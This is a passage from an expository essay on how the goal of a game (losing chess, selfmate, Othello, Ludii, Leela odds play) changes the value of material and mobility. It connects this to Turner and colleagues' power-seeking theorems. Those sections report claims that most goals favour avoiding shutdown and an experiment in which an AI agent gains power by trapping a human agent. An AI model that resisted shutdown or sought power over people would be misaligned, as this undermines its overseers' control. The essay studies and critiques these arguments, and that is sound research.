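In losing chess, every piece is a liability in the opening, so players don't profit from collecting material early. The effects of material are also small. An extra queen multiplies the opponent's odds by about 1.5, averaged over the game, whereas in ordinary chess it multiplies its owner's odds by about 42. Pav concludes that position matters far more than material in losing chess.

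Later in the game, rooks and bishops become assets while pawns get worse. Pav remarks that having only pawns is especially dangerous in the endgame because they can move so little. This suggests that pieces with many available squares help a player late in the game. The queen has the most squares but remains a liability, probably because the opponent can force it to capture along any line it controls. Having the move is a handicap at every stage, as in zugzwang, because a player with no capture available must still commit to a move.

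These figures come from human games, so Turing's objection to Slater applies to them too. Losing chess is also an imperfect test of a changed goal, because it changes the rules as well. Capture is compulsory, since players could otherwise decline any piece their opponents offered.

### Selfmate chess

Selfmate chess is a cleaner test because it keeps every rule and reverses only the aim. Suppose it is White's turn, and White has a king on h1, a queen on c1, a bishop on d5 and pawns on g2 and h2. Black has a king on h8, a rook on a8 and a pawn on h7.

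- **To give checkmate**, White plays Qb2. The queen checks along the long diagonal, the bishop guards g8, Black's own pawn blocks h7, and the rook cannot help.
- **To receive checkmate**, White plays Qa1. The queen gives the same check, but now the rook can take it. That is Black's only legal move, and it checkmates White's king, which is shut in behind its own pawns.

Both winning moves depend on taking away nearly all of Black's choices. Qb2 leaves Black with no legal move, and Qa1 leaves exactly one. Extra pieces make it easier to restrict the opponent, so material should usually help in selfmate chess as well.

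It helps only up to a point. In ordinary chess, White could also win by taking the rook with the bishop, but in selfmate chess that would remove the piece White needs. A lone king can never give checkmate, so a player who captures everything can no longer win. For the same reason, a player in trouble can try to give pieces away, which would make no sense in an ordinary game. If both players understand this, the opening might look strange after all.

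Composers of chess problems have long worked with selfmates, but they choose starting positions that make the solution possible. Lichess does not offer selfmate as a variant, so it has no data on selfmate equivalent to Pav's. The claim that early play in selfmate resembles ordinary chess therefore rests on reasoning about what forcing a move requires. That reasoning supports restricting the opponent better than it supports collecting material.

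### Othello

In Othello, the player with more discs at the end wins, but having more discs midway through the game is usually bad. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and all the trapped discs change colour. A player with no such move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

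A player therefore needs opposing discs that lie next to empty squares. In an artificial position with one black disc near the centre of the board and eight white discs surrounding it, White leads 8 to 1 but has no legal move, because the black disc touches no empty square. Black has eight moves, one just beyond the ring in each direction. In real games, a player who runs short of moves eventually has to play next to a corner, which often lets the opponent take the corner. A corner disc can never change colour, and it helps make the discs beside it safe.

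Paul Rosenbloom's IAGO, the leading Othello program of the early 1980s, scored the moves available now, the moves likely to become available, and how safe its discs were from being flipped. It had no term for the number of discs. BILL, a later program by Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan, also scored mobility. It beat Brian Rose, then the highest-rated American player, by 56 discs to 8. The win shows that a program can finish with most of the discs without trying to hold the most along the way, though it leaves open how much of BILL's strength came from mobility.

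### Changed rules in chess

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues kept the chess board but made nine small changes to the rules, one at a time. For each change, they trained AlphaZero from scratch and estimated piece values from the piece counts and results of 10,000 games it played against itself at one second a move. The table gives these values in pawns for ordinary chess and seven of the nine changes.

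| Rule | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns never move two squares | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Pawns may also step backwards | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns may move two squares from the third rank too | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.3 |
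| Pawns may always move two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may also step sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

When pawns can step sideways, the other four pieces each lose between 38 and 47 per cent of their value measured in pawns. The simplest explanation is that the pawn has become 1.6 to 1.9 times as valuable, which fits the idea that a piece's value comes largely from its potential mobility. Removing the pawn's two-square first move does not produce a similar rise in the other pieces' values, perhaps because each pawn can use that move only once.

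Only the stalemate rule changes the aim of the game, and the change is mild, since trapping the opponent's king still wins. Stalemates made up 37 per cent of the wins under this rule, but that figure overstates the rule's importance because AlphaZero often chose stalemate when it could have given checkmate. The rook's value fell by 15 per cent and the other pieces' values by 6 per cent or less.

Moving first also remained an advantage. In games played at one second a move, White scored between 51.0 and 56.8 per cent under every set of rules, and it scored highest where pawns could always move two squares.

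A more drastic rule change can shrink the value of material without reversing it. In atomic chess, a capture also removes the capturing piece and any surrounding pieces other than pawns. Pav found that a queen was still worth about ten pawns and a rook about five, but pieces were worth only a fifth to a third as many rating points as in ordinary chess.

### Hundreds of games at once

General game playing programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and must work out what is worth having in it. Jim Clune's program, which won the first international competition for such programs in 2005, estimated which player controlled a game partly by comparing how many moves each had. CadiaPlayer, which won in 2007 and 2008, relied instead on Monte Carlo search, which does not require guessing what is worth having.

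Ludii, which describes hundreds of traditional board games in a common language, lets researchers test such guesses on many games. *Automatic Generation of Board Game Manuals* (2021) explains that many of Ludii's games come with weighted heuristics, such as material and mobility, set by either the game's designer or an automatic process. In *General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions*, Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues (2021) compared the heuristics in 695 games for two or more players with no hidden information. Each program searched two plies and evaluated positions with a single heuristic, and its opponents used the others. The researchers tested each heuristic in both normal and reversed form. Reversed mobility, for example, gives higher scores to positions with fewer legal moves.

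| Heuristic | Average win rate | Games where it was the single best | Win rate in reverse | Games where the reverse was the single best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material (number of pieces) | 62.1% | 181 (26%) | 39.9% | 12 (1.7%) |
| Mobility (number of legal moves) | 57.8% | 65 (9%) | 43.6% | 13 (1.9%) |
| Influence (number of different squares one can move to) | 57.6% | 53 (8%) | 44.7% | 6 (0.9%) |
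| Line completion (potential to form rows) | 54.9% | 73 (11%) | 44.3% | 3 (0.4%) |
| Closeness to the centre | 54.5% | 37 (5%) | 44.6% | 13 (1.9%) |
| Always zero | 48.5% | 0 | – | – |

Aiming for more pieces and more moves is thus a good first guess in an unknown game. Mobility or influence was the single best heuristic in 17 per cent of the games. The two measure nearly the same thing, so each probably kept the other out of first place in some games. The study does not report how often each heuristic beat the one that always returns zero, which would show more directly how many games each one helps in.

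Always using material wins 62.1 per cent of the time, well short of the 78.7 per cent or so that the best heuristic for each game would win. Stephenson and colleagues trained a model to predict the best heuristic from a game's rules, and its choices would win 71.0 per cent. Which advantages are worth having therefore depends a good deal on the rules, and much of this can be predicted from them.

The 695 games are also not a random sample of possible aims, because they are games that people invented and kept playing. Grouping them by the concepts in their rules puts 522 in one cluster, and the rest are mostly dice races and sowing games like mancala. People may prefer games in which pieces and choices are useful, since a game in which both were a disadvantage would often end quickly or leave the players little to do.

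### Which quantities survive

The value of material depends on the aim of the game. Material helps in most Ludii games, but in losing chess it is mostly a liability, in Othello it usually hurts until late in the game, and in selfmate chess a player can have too much of it. King safety matters only in games where players want to keep their kings. The right to move is an advantage under all of AlphaZero's modified rules but a handicap in losing chess.

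A player's own mobility does better. It helps in Othello, probably helps in selfmate chess, and is among the best general heuristics in Ludii. Its value is less clear in losing chess, because a player with no moves left wins, and a piece that can reach many squares can also be forced to capture on them.

Reducing the opponent's choices is useful in all four games considered here in detail, including losing chess, where it decides the game. But all four are contests, so this may not hold for goals in general. People also chose the aims of these games, whereas Turner and colleagues' theorems average over random reward functions.

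## The power-seeking theorems applied to a game

The experiments with losing chess, selfmate chess and the games in Ludii each test a quantity against a chosen aim. Another method is to consider every aim that an environment allows and count how many make a given move the best one. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) did this for a single agent in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and proved that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is best for most aims. The theorems need some adjustment to apply to board games, which have two players.

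### States, rewards and POWER

The theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the present state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, which the agent collects each time it is in that state.

The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its size. With γ = 0.5, a reward three steps away counts for an eighth. With γ near 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as the next one. A policy assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy achieves the largest possible total of discounted rewards. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is that total when the agent starts from state s with reward function R.

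Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they average the optimal value over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence, and the fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step.

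Suppose each state's reward is an independent, uniform random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a state it can never leave collects the same reward forever, and the POWER of that state is the average reward, 1/2. If the agent can step from s to any of three such states, it goes to the one with the highest reward, so the POWER of s is the average of the highest of three draws, 3/4, as with random leaf scores.

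The discount rate affects which options count. Consider an agent on a 3-by-3 grid that can stay where it is or step up, down, left or right. With γ close to 0, only its next square matters, so POWER is about 3/4 in a corner, 4/5 on an edge and 5/6 in the centre. With γ close to 1, the agent can walk to the best square from anywhere and stay there, so POWER is about 9/10 on every square. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if two states can each be reached from the other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ.

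Chess engines value both short-term and long-term options. A mobility term resembles POWER with a low discount rate, because it counts the moves the pieces can make next, and a badly placed knight can usually move to a better square. Material resembles POWER with a high discount rate, because a lost rook can be replaced only by promoting a pawn.

### What "most" means

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If only a dead end ever carries a reward, the dead end has the most POWER. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives this dependence as one reason the concept is likely to have limited use in prediction.

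To deal with the problem, Turner and colleagues take any reward function, reassign its rewards to the states in every possible way, and call the resulting collection its orbit. One action is better than another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it is better under at least as many reward functions as it is worse, so "most" can mean exactly half.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the count with a simplified Pac-Man, the arcade game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can finish with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

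| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

For either goal that makes dying best, swapping the ghost's reward with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. Each goal that favours dying therefore produces two that favour survival, and no two swaps produce the same goal. The argument works for any three different rewards. It requires only that the larger set of outcomes can match the smaller one and that the swapped goals count as possible goals.

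In the full game of Pac-Man, the player can reach thousands of lasting outcomes by staying alive, while going left leads only to a "game over" screen. Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent maximising its long-run average reward would avoid the ghost under most reward functions. Most of those reward functions are very different from Pac-Man's score.

Their theorems extend this argument in two directions:

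- **Keeping options open.** Suppose that everything the agent could do after action b has a copy, with the states relabelled, among the things it could do after action a. If the two branches stay separate, a is optimal for most reward functions compared with b, and it usually leads to more POWER. This holds at every discount rate, but few environments contain such exact copies.
- **Larger sets of end states.** When only long-run average reward matters (γ = 1), the routes no longer need to match. It is enough that the patterns of states the agent can keep up for ever after one choice include a copy of those after the other.

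Turner and colleagues apply the first result to a robot in a room with a vase. For most goals, the robot would avoid immediately breaking the vase, since that would leave it fewer options. They apply the second to shutdown. If shutdown is permanent, an agent does better in the long run by avoiding it for most goals.

### Tic-tac-toe with random goals

Turner's board-game example is tic-tac-toe. The agent plays O, and a fixed rule supplies X's reply to each of its moves. When the game ends, the agent stays at the final board forever and keeps collecting the reward for it. Each board has an independent random reward, and the agent cares almost entirely about the long run, so only the final board matters.

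In Turner's position, one move keeps the game going and can lead to five final boards. Each of the other five moves ends the game at once. Each of the ten final boards is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the move that keeps the game going is best for 50 per cent of goals and each game-ending move is best for 10 per cent.

A position with these numbers is easy to construct. The squares are numbered 1 to 9 from the top left, row by row. X has squares 2 and 5 and threatens to complete the middle column on 8. O has square 1 and is to move.

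| O's move | X's reply | Final boards within reach | Share of goals for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 6, 7 or 9 | 8, winning | 1 for each move | 10% for each move |
| 8 | 7, threatening 3 | 5 | 50% |

After O blocks on 8 and X replies on 7, O can lose at once by playing 4, 6 or 9. If O blocks again on 3, X plays 4 and threatens 6. O can then block on 6 and draw, or play 9 and lose, which adds two boards.

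The block has the most POWER of the six moves, 5/6 compared with 1/2 for each of the others, but it is best for only half of all goals. For the other half, one of the five moves that lose at once is best.

Nine of the ten final boards are defeats for O, and the tenth is a draw. Ordinary tic-tac-toe, which scores the draw 0 and each defeat −1, is one of the goals in the count. Giving the 0 to each board in turn, and −1 to the rest, produces ten goals. The block is best for five of them, including ordinary tic-tac-toe. In the other five, O's aim is to lose in one particular way.

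The advantage of blocking also depends on the agent's patience. With γ close to 0, only the board after X's next reply matters. There are six such boards, one for each move, so the block is best for only one goal in six.

### The same count as in random minimaxing

Beal and Smith's chess program made the same kind of comparison. Each set of random leaf scores is in effect a random goal over the positions where the search stops. When a two-ply search compared a move allowing two replies with a move allowing four, the lowest of the six scores fell under the move with four replies two-thirds of the time. In the tic-tac-toe position, the highest of ten rewards falls under the block half the time. Both results follow because the most extreme of several independent draws is more likely to be in the larger group. A one-ply search with random scores doesn't favor mobility for the same reason that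 an agent with γ close to 0 doesn't favor the block.

In the chess program, however, the random numbers replace missing knowledge about one goal, winning, while in the theorems they are the goals themselves. Neither count shows that the favoured move helps to win. Levene and Fenner had to assume that mobility is good in the game being played, and Turner and colleagues' results do not establish whether winning is among the majority of goals that favour the move.

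### Treating a game as an MDP

The theorems apply to a board game only if several conditions hold. The state must contain everything that affects future play, which in chess includes castling rights and the positions that have already occurred, because repetition leads to a draw. The agent must see the whole state, which rules out Fog of War chess. It must also play optimally for its goal, which is easy in tic-tac-toe but which no engine can do in chess. The opponent must follow a fixed rule, possibly with some randomness, so that its replies can be treated as part of the environment.

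Even then, the options in the theorem differ from the ones that chess players count. Taking an enemy knight makes nearly every final position with that knight on the board unreachable. If goals are random rewards on final positions, an agent would probably have some reason to leave the knight alone, as the robot does with the vase. An engine that plays to win takes the knight because the knight helps the opponent, but this reason is missing in an MDP, where the opponent has no aims.

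An opponent who makes choices can change the count. Suppose the agent can either end the game at once, with one possible outcome, or continue. If it continues, the opponent chooses one of three replies, and each reply lets the agent choose between a different pair of final outcomes. The agent's rewards for the seven outcomes are random and independent.

| Opponent's aim | What the agent gets by continuing | Share of goals for which continuing is best |
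|---|---|---|
| The same as the agent's | The best of six outcomes | 86% |
| Unrelated to the agent's, and predictable | The best of two outcomes | 67% |
| The opposite of the agent's | The lowest of three values, each the better of two outcomes | 46% |

When the other player opposes the agent, keeping the game open is slightly worse than ending it, because the opponent has more choices than the agent. If the opponent had only two replies, continuing would be best for 53 per cent of goals. Turner's version fixes the opponent's replies, so it doesn't show this effect. For the same reason, his count leaves out the benefit of restricting the opponent, which helped in all four games examined earlier.

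### POWER for two players

Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner, extended the definition to games with several players, each with a range of possible goals. A player's POWER is the best result the player could get against the others' current strategies, averaged over those goals. In a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards add up to a fixed total, their POWER adds up to at least that total. It equals the total only at a Nash equilibrium, where every player is making the best response to the others.

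Stavrianos illustrates this with chess, scoring a win as +1 and a loss as −1. If two beginners play so badly that a perfect reply would beat either of them, each has a POWER of 1 and their POWER sums to 2. If both played perfectly, the sum would be 0. As players improve, they lose the chance to exploit each other's mistakes, and one player can gain POWER only if the other loses it.

In this example each player has only one goal, so POWER is the best result available, which an engine's evaluation is meant to estimate. A lost position with 30 legal moves therefore has no more POWER than a lost position with one. POWER differs from an evaluation only when it averages over several goals.

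Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, measured POWER for two agents in computer experiments. He credits the idea to an online comment by David Xu that described the mobility-seeking of chess engines with random evaluations as a case of instrumental convergence. Agent H represents a human and agent A represents a powerful AI. H learned the best policy for each of many random reward functions while A moved at random. Harris then froze H's policies and let A learn the best response to each. He calculated both agents' POWER for every combination of positions.

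The first experiments used a 3-by-3 grid on which the two agents could share a square. When both always had the same goal, their POWER was identical everywhere. When their goals were unrelated, H had the most POWER when it was in the centre and A was in a corner. Across the 81 combinations of positions, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5. This conflict disappeared only when the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2.

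The agents could not touch, but A's position still mattered to H because each combination of positions had its own reward. When A moved, the rewards available to H changed. H had also learned its policies against an opponent that moved at random, and A could exploit those policies. Both features make conflict more likely, so the experiments do not show how often agents with unrelated goals would compete elsewhere.

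Harris then moved the agents to a maze with 31 cells and forbade them to occupy the same cell. The effect of this rule depended on the discount rate:

- **With a low discount rate**, both agents had less POWER when they were next to each other, because each blocked the other's way. They therefore shared an interest in keeping apart, and their POWER conflicted less than without the rule.
- **With a high discount rate**, A had the most POWER when H was in a dead-end corridor and A was close enough to shut it in. Their POWER conflicted more than without the rule.

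Shutting H in became valuable fairly abruptly as Harris raised the discount rate. Similarly, a chess bishop trapped behind pawns is worth little to its owner, and an engine that searches too shallowly may not see the trap coming. But Harris calls his results anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. He has also said that his definition has little to offer for chess or Go, because it assumes that one side learns while the other stays fixed, whereas two players of similar strength both adapt.

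### When the preference disappears

The counting argument works only if one move leads to a larger set of outcomes than the other. If two moves lead to equally many outcomes that can be paired off, swapping the paired outcomes turns a goal that favours the first move into one that favours the second, and vice versa, so the two moves are best for equally many goals. This happens, for example, with random minimaxing in a tree where every position has the same number of moves.

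Whether two moves lead to equally many outcomes depends on what counts as an outcome. In the tic-tac-toe position, suppose that O presses one of six keys every turn for a fixed number of turns, even after the game has ended and the keys do nothing, and that the state records every key pressed. Each first move then leads to the same number of complete records. If goals are random rewards on those records, the block is best for one goal in six, like every other move.

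Turner gives a more extreme example. An agent flips one pixel of a 100-by-100 image at each of 50 steps, but if it flips a certain pixel first, its later actions have no effect. Flipping that pixel first leaves one possible sequence of images, while flipping any other leaves 10^196. For almost all goals that depend on the images, the agent should start with a different pixel. If goals can also depend on the agent's actions, this no longer holds, because every first action leads to the same number of possible action sequences.

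In online discussion of the theorems, a critic objected that one could add a record of past actions to any environment, for instance by putting a security camera in the room. Turner agreed that most goals over states that include such a record would favour no particular action, but answered that the goals people would want to give an agent have much more structure and rarely depend on a log of its actions. This is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on a judgement about which goals are plausible, which the count over orbits does not provide.

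### When the move with more POWER is not the likely best

A move that clearly leads to more POWER may still be the wrong move for most goals. Suppose a school-leaver can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third and still allows college afterwards. Each career has an independent random reward, and the student cares about the long run.

| First step | Careers still available | POWER | Share of goals for which it is best |
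|---|---|---|---|
| Trade school | 3 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| College | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Trade school keeps all three careers available, but it is a detour for anyone whose best career requires college. Turner and colleagues use an environment with these same figures to prove that more POWER does not imply a better chance of being optimal. The theorem about larger sets of end states still gives the right answer because it concerns where the agent ends up. Two of the three careers require college, so most goals lead the agent to college.

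The same reasoning explains why an agent rarely keeps its options open forever. Staying at a junction from which it can reach every end state preserves the most POWER, but most goals give the highest reward to one of those end states, and reaching it means giving up the others.

The theorems are therefore most reliable when the agent cannot undo its choice and the two options lead to sets of end states that do not overlap. The choice in the tic-tac-toe position meets both conditions. Many choices in chess do not, because different move orders can lead to the same position and pieces can return to earlier squares.

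### From optimal to retargetable decisions

The original theorems cover only agents that play optimally. Turner and Tadepalli replaced this requirement with a weaker one called retargetability. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces an outcome with some probability. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if some rearrangement turns every setting that makes A more likely into one that makes B more likely. Then, within every orbit, at least as many settings make B more likely as make A more likely.

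If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, B is more likely for at least n times as many settings. The tic-tac-toe position has five ways to swap the reward for losing after a move to square 3 with the reward for a board reached through the block. The block is therefore better than square 3 for at least five times as many goals as the reverse.

Some procedures meet the condition without maximising anything. In the simplified Pac-Man, choosing an outcome at random meets it, because the player survives two-thirds of the time whatever its goal is. A procedure that always heads for the ghost does not meet it, because changing its settings never changes what it does.

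Turner and Tadepalli's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player collects treasure in a series of dangerous rooms. They ask whether a learning algorithm trained on the game would produce a player that leaves the first room. The answer depends on how well the algorithm explores:

1. DQN, an early deep-learning method for Atari games, never learns to leave the first room, whatever the rewards for the items. It is not retargetable towards the other rooms.
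2. A better algorithm can explore three more rooms and find a sword there, while the first room contains only a key. If the key is worth more than the sword, the trained player stays. Swapping the two values makes it leave.
3. Algorithms that explore the whole level can reach many more combinations of items, nearly all of them outside the first room, so they should leave for a larger share of reward settings.

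Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be generally more retargetable, because people want methods they can apply to many tasks. They speculate that sufficiently capable agents trained in the real world would seek power under most reward settings. They also list cases where their results would not be worrying, such as an agent whose aims match human interests or a procedure that is retargetable only over its immediate actions.

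Game engines fit this picture. A minimax search heads for the leaves with the highest scores, so changing the scores changes where it goes. At one ply, the search is retargetable only over its next move. The preference for mobility appears with more plies, when the search is retargetable over later positions. AlphaZero's training is retargetable over results, since its programmers could train it to value something other than winning. Tomašev and colleagues made a small change of this kind when they counted stalemate as a win.

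### Turner's later verdict

In May 2023, Turner added a note to an essay in which he had extended the theorems beyond MDPs. He still considered the essay's narrow technical claims correct, but called it "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. His main reasons were that real-world policies are not optimal and that reward functions are not goals. In most training, a reward determines how the network's parameters change, and obtaining that reward need not be the trained network's goal. He thought the work on retargetability was more realistic because it had moved away from optimal policies and treated rewards more carefully.

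The objection about reward has less force for game engines, because a minimax engine does maximise its scores. AlphaZero is a mixed case. The result of each game only adjusts its network, and the part that proposes moves could acquire habits that do not help it win. But its search explicitly looks for moves with a high estimated result. The objection about optimality applies to every chess engine, although they do meet the weaker condition of retargetability.

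Turner's reasons don't settle which goals to count. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the members of an orbit are not equally likely in practice. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, goes further and denies that such theorems show that agents would seek power on a catastrophic scale. Possible and actual goals differ especially widely for a board game. A tic-tac-toe programmer wants O to avoid losing, which is one of the ten goals in that orbit, and can see that the block is right without counting the other nine.

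## When engines give options up, and what that says about prediction

According to Turner and colleagues' theorems, most goals favour keeping options open. A chess engine has one goal and often gives up options to reach it. The positions where it does so show the limits of predicting one program's behaviour from a general tendency.

### Trading pieces and forcing moves

Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on a4, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on e7, a rook on d8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White has 21 legal moves. If White exchanges rooks with 1. Rxd8 Kxd8, only 9 remain.

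The exchange is still good. Black's king now has to chase the a-pawn while White's king wins the pawns on the other wing. With rooks on the board, Black's rook could attack the a-pawn from a distance, and many such endings are drawn. Shannon's formula scores the two positions almost the same, +0.2 for White before the exchange and +0.3 after it. An engine finds the exchange by searching further or by evaluating pawn endings better.

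Forcing moves cut down both sides' choices faster. Suppose White has a king on g1, a queen on c4, a knight on h6 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, while Black has a king on h8, a queen on a8, a rook on f8 and pawns on g7 and h7. White has 37 legal moves and plays Qg8+. The knight guards g8, so Black's king cannot take the queen, and Black's only legal reply is Rxg8. White now has 12 legal moves, and one of them, Nf7, is checkmate.

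Strong engines also trade pieces when neither side is ahead. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) had Leela play 100 games against itself, searching 1,000 positions per move. Both sides quickly exchanged pieces and reached drawn endgames, with about one decisive game for every twenty draws.

### Giving up material for activity

A sacrifice can also help a player gradually, even when no checkmate is foreseeable. Silver and colleagues published ten games from AlphaZero's 2017 match against Stockfish. In one of them AlphaZero, playing White, gave up a pawn in the opening. On move 19 it played a rook to e1 and let Black's king capture a knight on h6, which left White four points behind by the usual count of piece values.

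Black's knight stayed on its starting square, b8, until move 36, and the rook on a8 never moved. AlphaZero exchanged queens on move 38 and captured the rook on move 39. AlphaZero then had a rook and three pawns against a knight and five pawns, which is equal by the usual piece values, but its pieces were far more active and it won on move 56.

If material is stored mobility, AlphaZero traded some of it for moves its other pieces could make immediately. It is hard to say whether White had more or fewer options after the sacrifice, because White had fewer pieces but Black could not use all of its extra ones.

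### Contempt

Engines can also have a reason to avoid trades. ChessEngineLab, a blog about chess engines, points out that a position may be equal because neither side has winning chances or because both do. An engine maximising its expected score against an equal opponent has no reason to prefer either kind, but against a weaker opponent, a position where both sides have chances is much better.

One simple model of a 400-point rating advantage makes the ratio of wins to losses ten times as large. It multiplies the chance of winning by the square root of ten, divides the chance of losing by the same number, and then rescales the chances of a win, draw and loss so that they add up to 100 per cent.

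| Position | Opponent | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Equal | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.50 |
| Sharp | Equal | 35% | 30% | 35% | 0.50 |
| Quiet | 400 points weaker | 15% | 84% | 1% | 0.57 |
| Sharp | 400 points weaker | 73% | 20% | 7% | 0.83 |

Contempt is a setting that makes an engine assume its opponent is weaker. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023), Leela's network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and the program adjusts them for a rating difference that the user enters. An earlier method changed the score of a draw, but had little effect on which openings Leela chose. Matthew Sadler writes in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* that the newer setting makes Leela play more sharply, and that how much sharper depends on the rating gap.

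An engine that trades into a drawn ending will keep the pieces on the board when contempt is switched on, because the setting changes its estimate of the opponent but not its goal.

### Playing without a queen

The Leela project has taken this further with versions that start the game without a knight, a rook or a queen. An engine that plays the objectively best moves is poorly suited to these handicaps. It assumes the opponent will find the best replies, so every line looks lost and it has little basis for choosing one that is difficult for the opponent.

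Joshi measured the problem in games where Leela started without its queen. With ordinary search, Leela's results against a fixed opponent improved as it searched more positions, then got worse. With Joshi's alternative, called search-contempt, the results kept improving.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
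| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Search-contempt changes how the program explores the opponent's moves. At each position where the opponent is to move, the program searches normally up to a set number of visits, then freezes the proportions in which it has tried the replies. It searches its own moves normally throughout.

Suppose Leela can set a trap. The natural reply would give Leela an expected score of 0.9, but a less obvious reply refutes the trap and leaves Leela with 0.1. A quiet move would give it 0.2. If four of the first five visits go to the natural reply and Leela then freezes those proportions, it values the trap at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and sets it. An ordinary search would eventually send nearly all its visits to the refutation, value the trap at about 0.1, and play the quiet move.

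The change added about 150 Elo points against people online. The developers also train special networks for these games. Kolby Mcgowan, who has generated some of the training games, explained in the TalkChess thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that a network trains by playing a piece down against another network that imitates human play. The two never swap sides, so the network learns which good moves people tend to miss.

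In November 2025, players at a Jerusalem chess club tested the rook-odds version in serious games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games it played without a rook. Its opponents, rated 2166 on average, had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed. The players who beat it simplified into winning endgames, and none had a Lichess accuracy score below 97 per cent.

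In March 2026, Leela played blitz against titled players, starting without its queen while they started without a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), it scored over 86 per cent in about the first 300 games against international masters and a grandmaster, who had three minutes for the whole game. When players got an extra second per move, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, beat it overall, 20–14.

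These versions of Leela usually avoid exchanges. In the TalkChess thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), a contributor noted that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura was visibly frustrated when the program declined to trade pieces. Sadler adds that an engine giving odds often has to worsen its position further, for example by sacrificing more pawns, to create winning chances.

But Leela does not always keep the position open. In the queen-for-knight games it often aimed for closed positions, where its opponents could not see how to win without giving back material. Its play also departs from Levene and Fenner's mobility assumption, that a good move restricts the opponent's choices. Against a person, Leela can do better by leaving ten plausible replies than by leaving two, if only one reply is good in each case.

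A rule such as "engines keep their options open" would therefore fail whether an engine is ahead or far behind. An engine that is ahead trades pieces, and one that is far behind keeps them on or locks the position, depending on which is harder for the opponent. All of these engines play for the result of the game, and predicting their moves requires knowing the position and what the engine assumes about its opponent.

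### Counting goals that the agent does not have

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the power-seeking theorems. The theorems count how many rearrangements of a goal favour an action, but an agent acts on the goal it has. Thorstad imagines someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. If blackmail and murder are also possible, most rearrangements of the person's values favour a crime, but the extra options don't make the person more likely to commit one.

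Exchanging rooks, like capturing a knight, rules out many final positions, so most random goals would probably favour keeping the rooks. An engine known to play for a win will exchange them anyway.

When the goal is uncertain, though, the count is still evidence. In the tic-tac-toe position described earlier, blocking is best for ordinary play and for five of the ten goals that each favour a single final board. Suppose an observer is 90 per cent sure that the program plays ordinary tic-tac-toe, and otherwise treats the ten goals as equally likely. The observer should give the block a probability of 95 per cent. Without the count, the observer would spread the remaining 10 per cent evenly over the six moves and give the block 92 per cent. If the observer is only 10 per cent sure of ordinary play, the probability is 55 per cent with the count and 25 per cent without it.

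The count is therefore most useful when an observer knows little about the goal. Its usefulness also depends on treating the unknown goals as equally likely, an assumption Thorstad disputes for agents that learn their values in reasonably well-chosen surroundings. An ordinary upbringing, for example, is more likely to lead to kindness than to robbery.

### Dreamland and the blocked position

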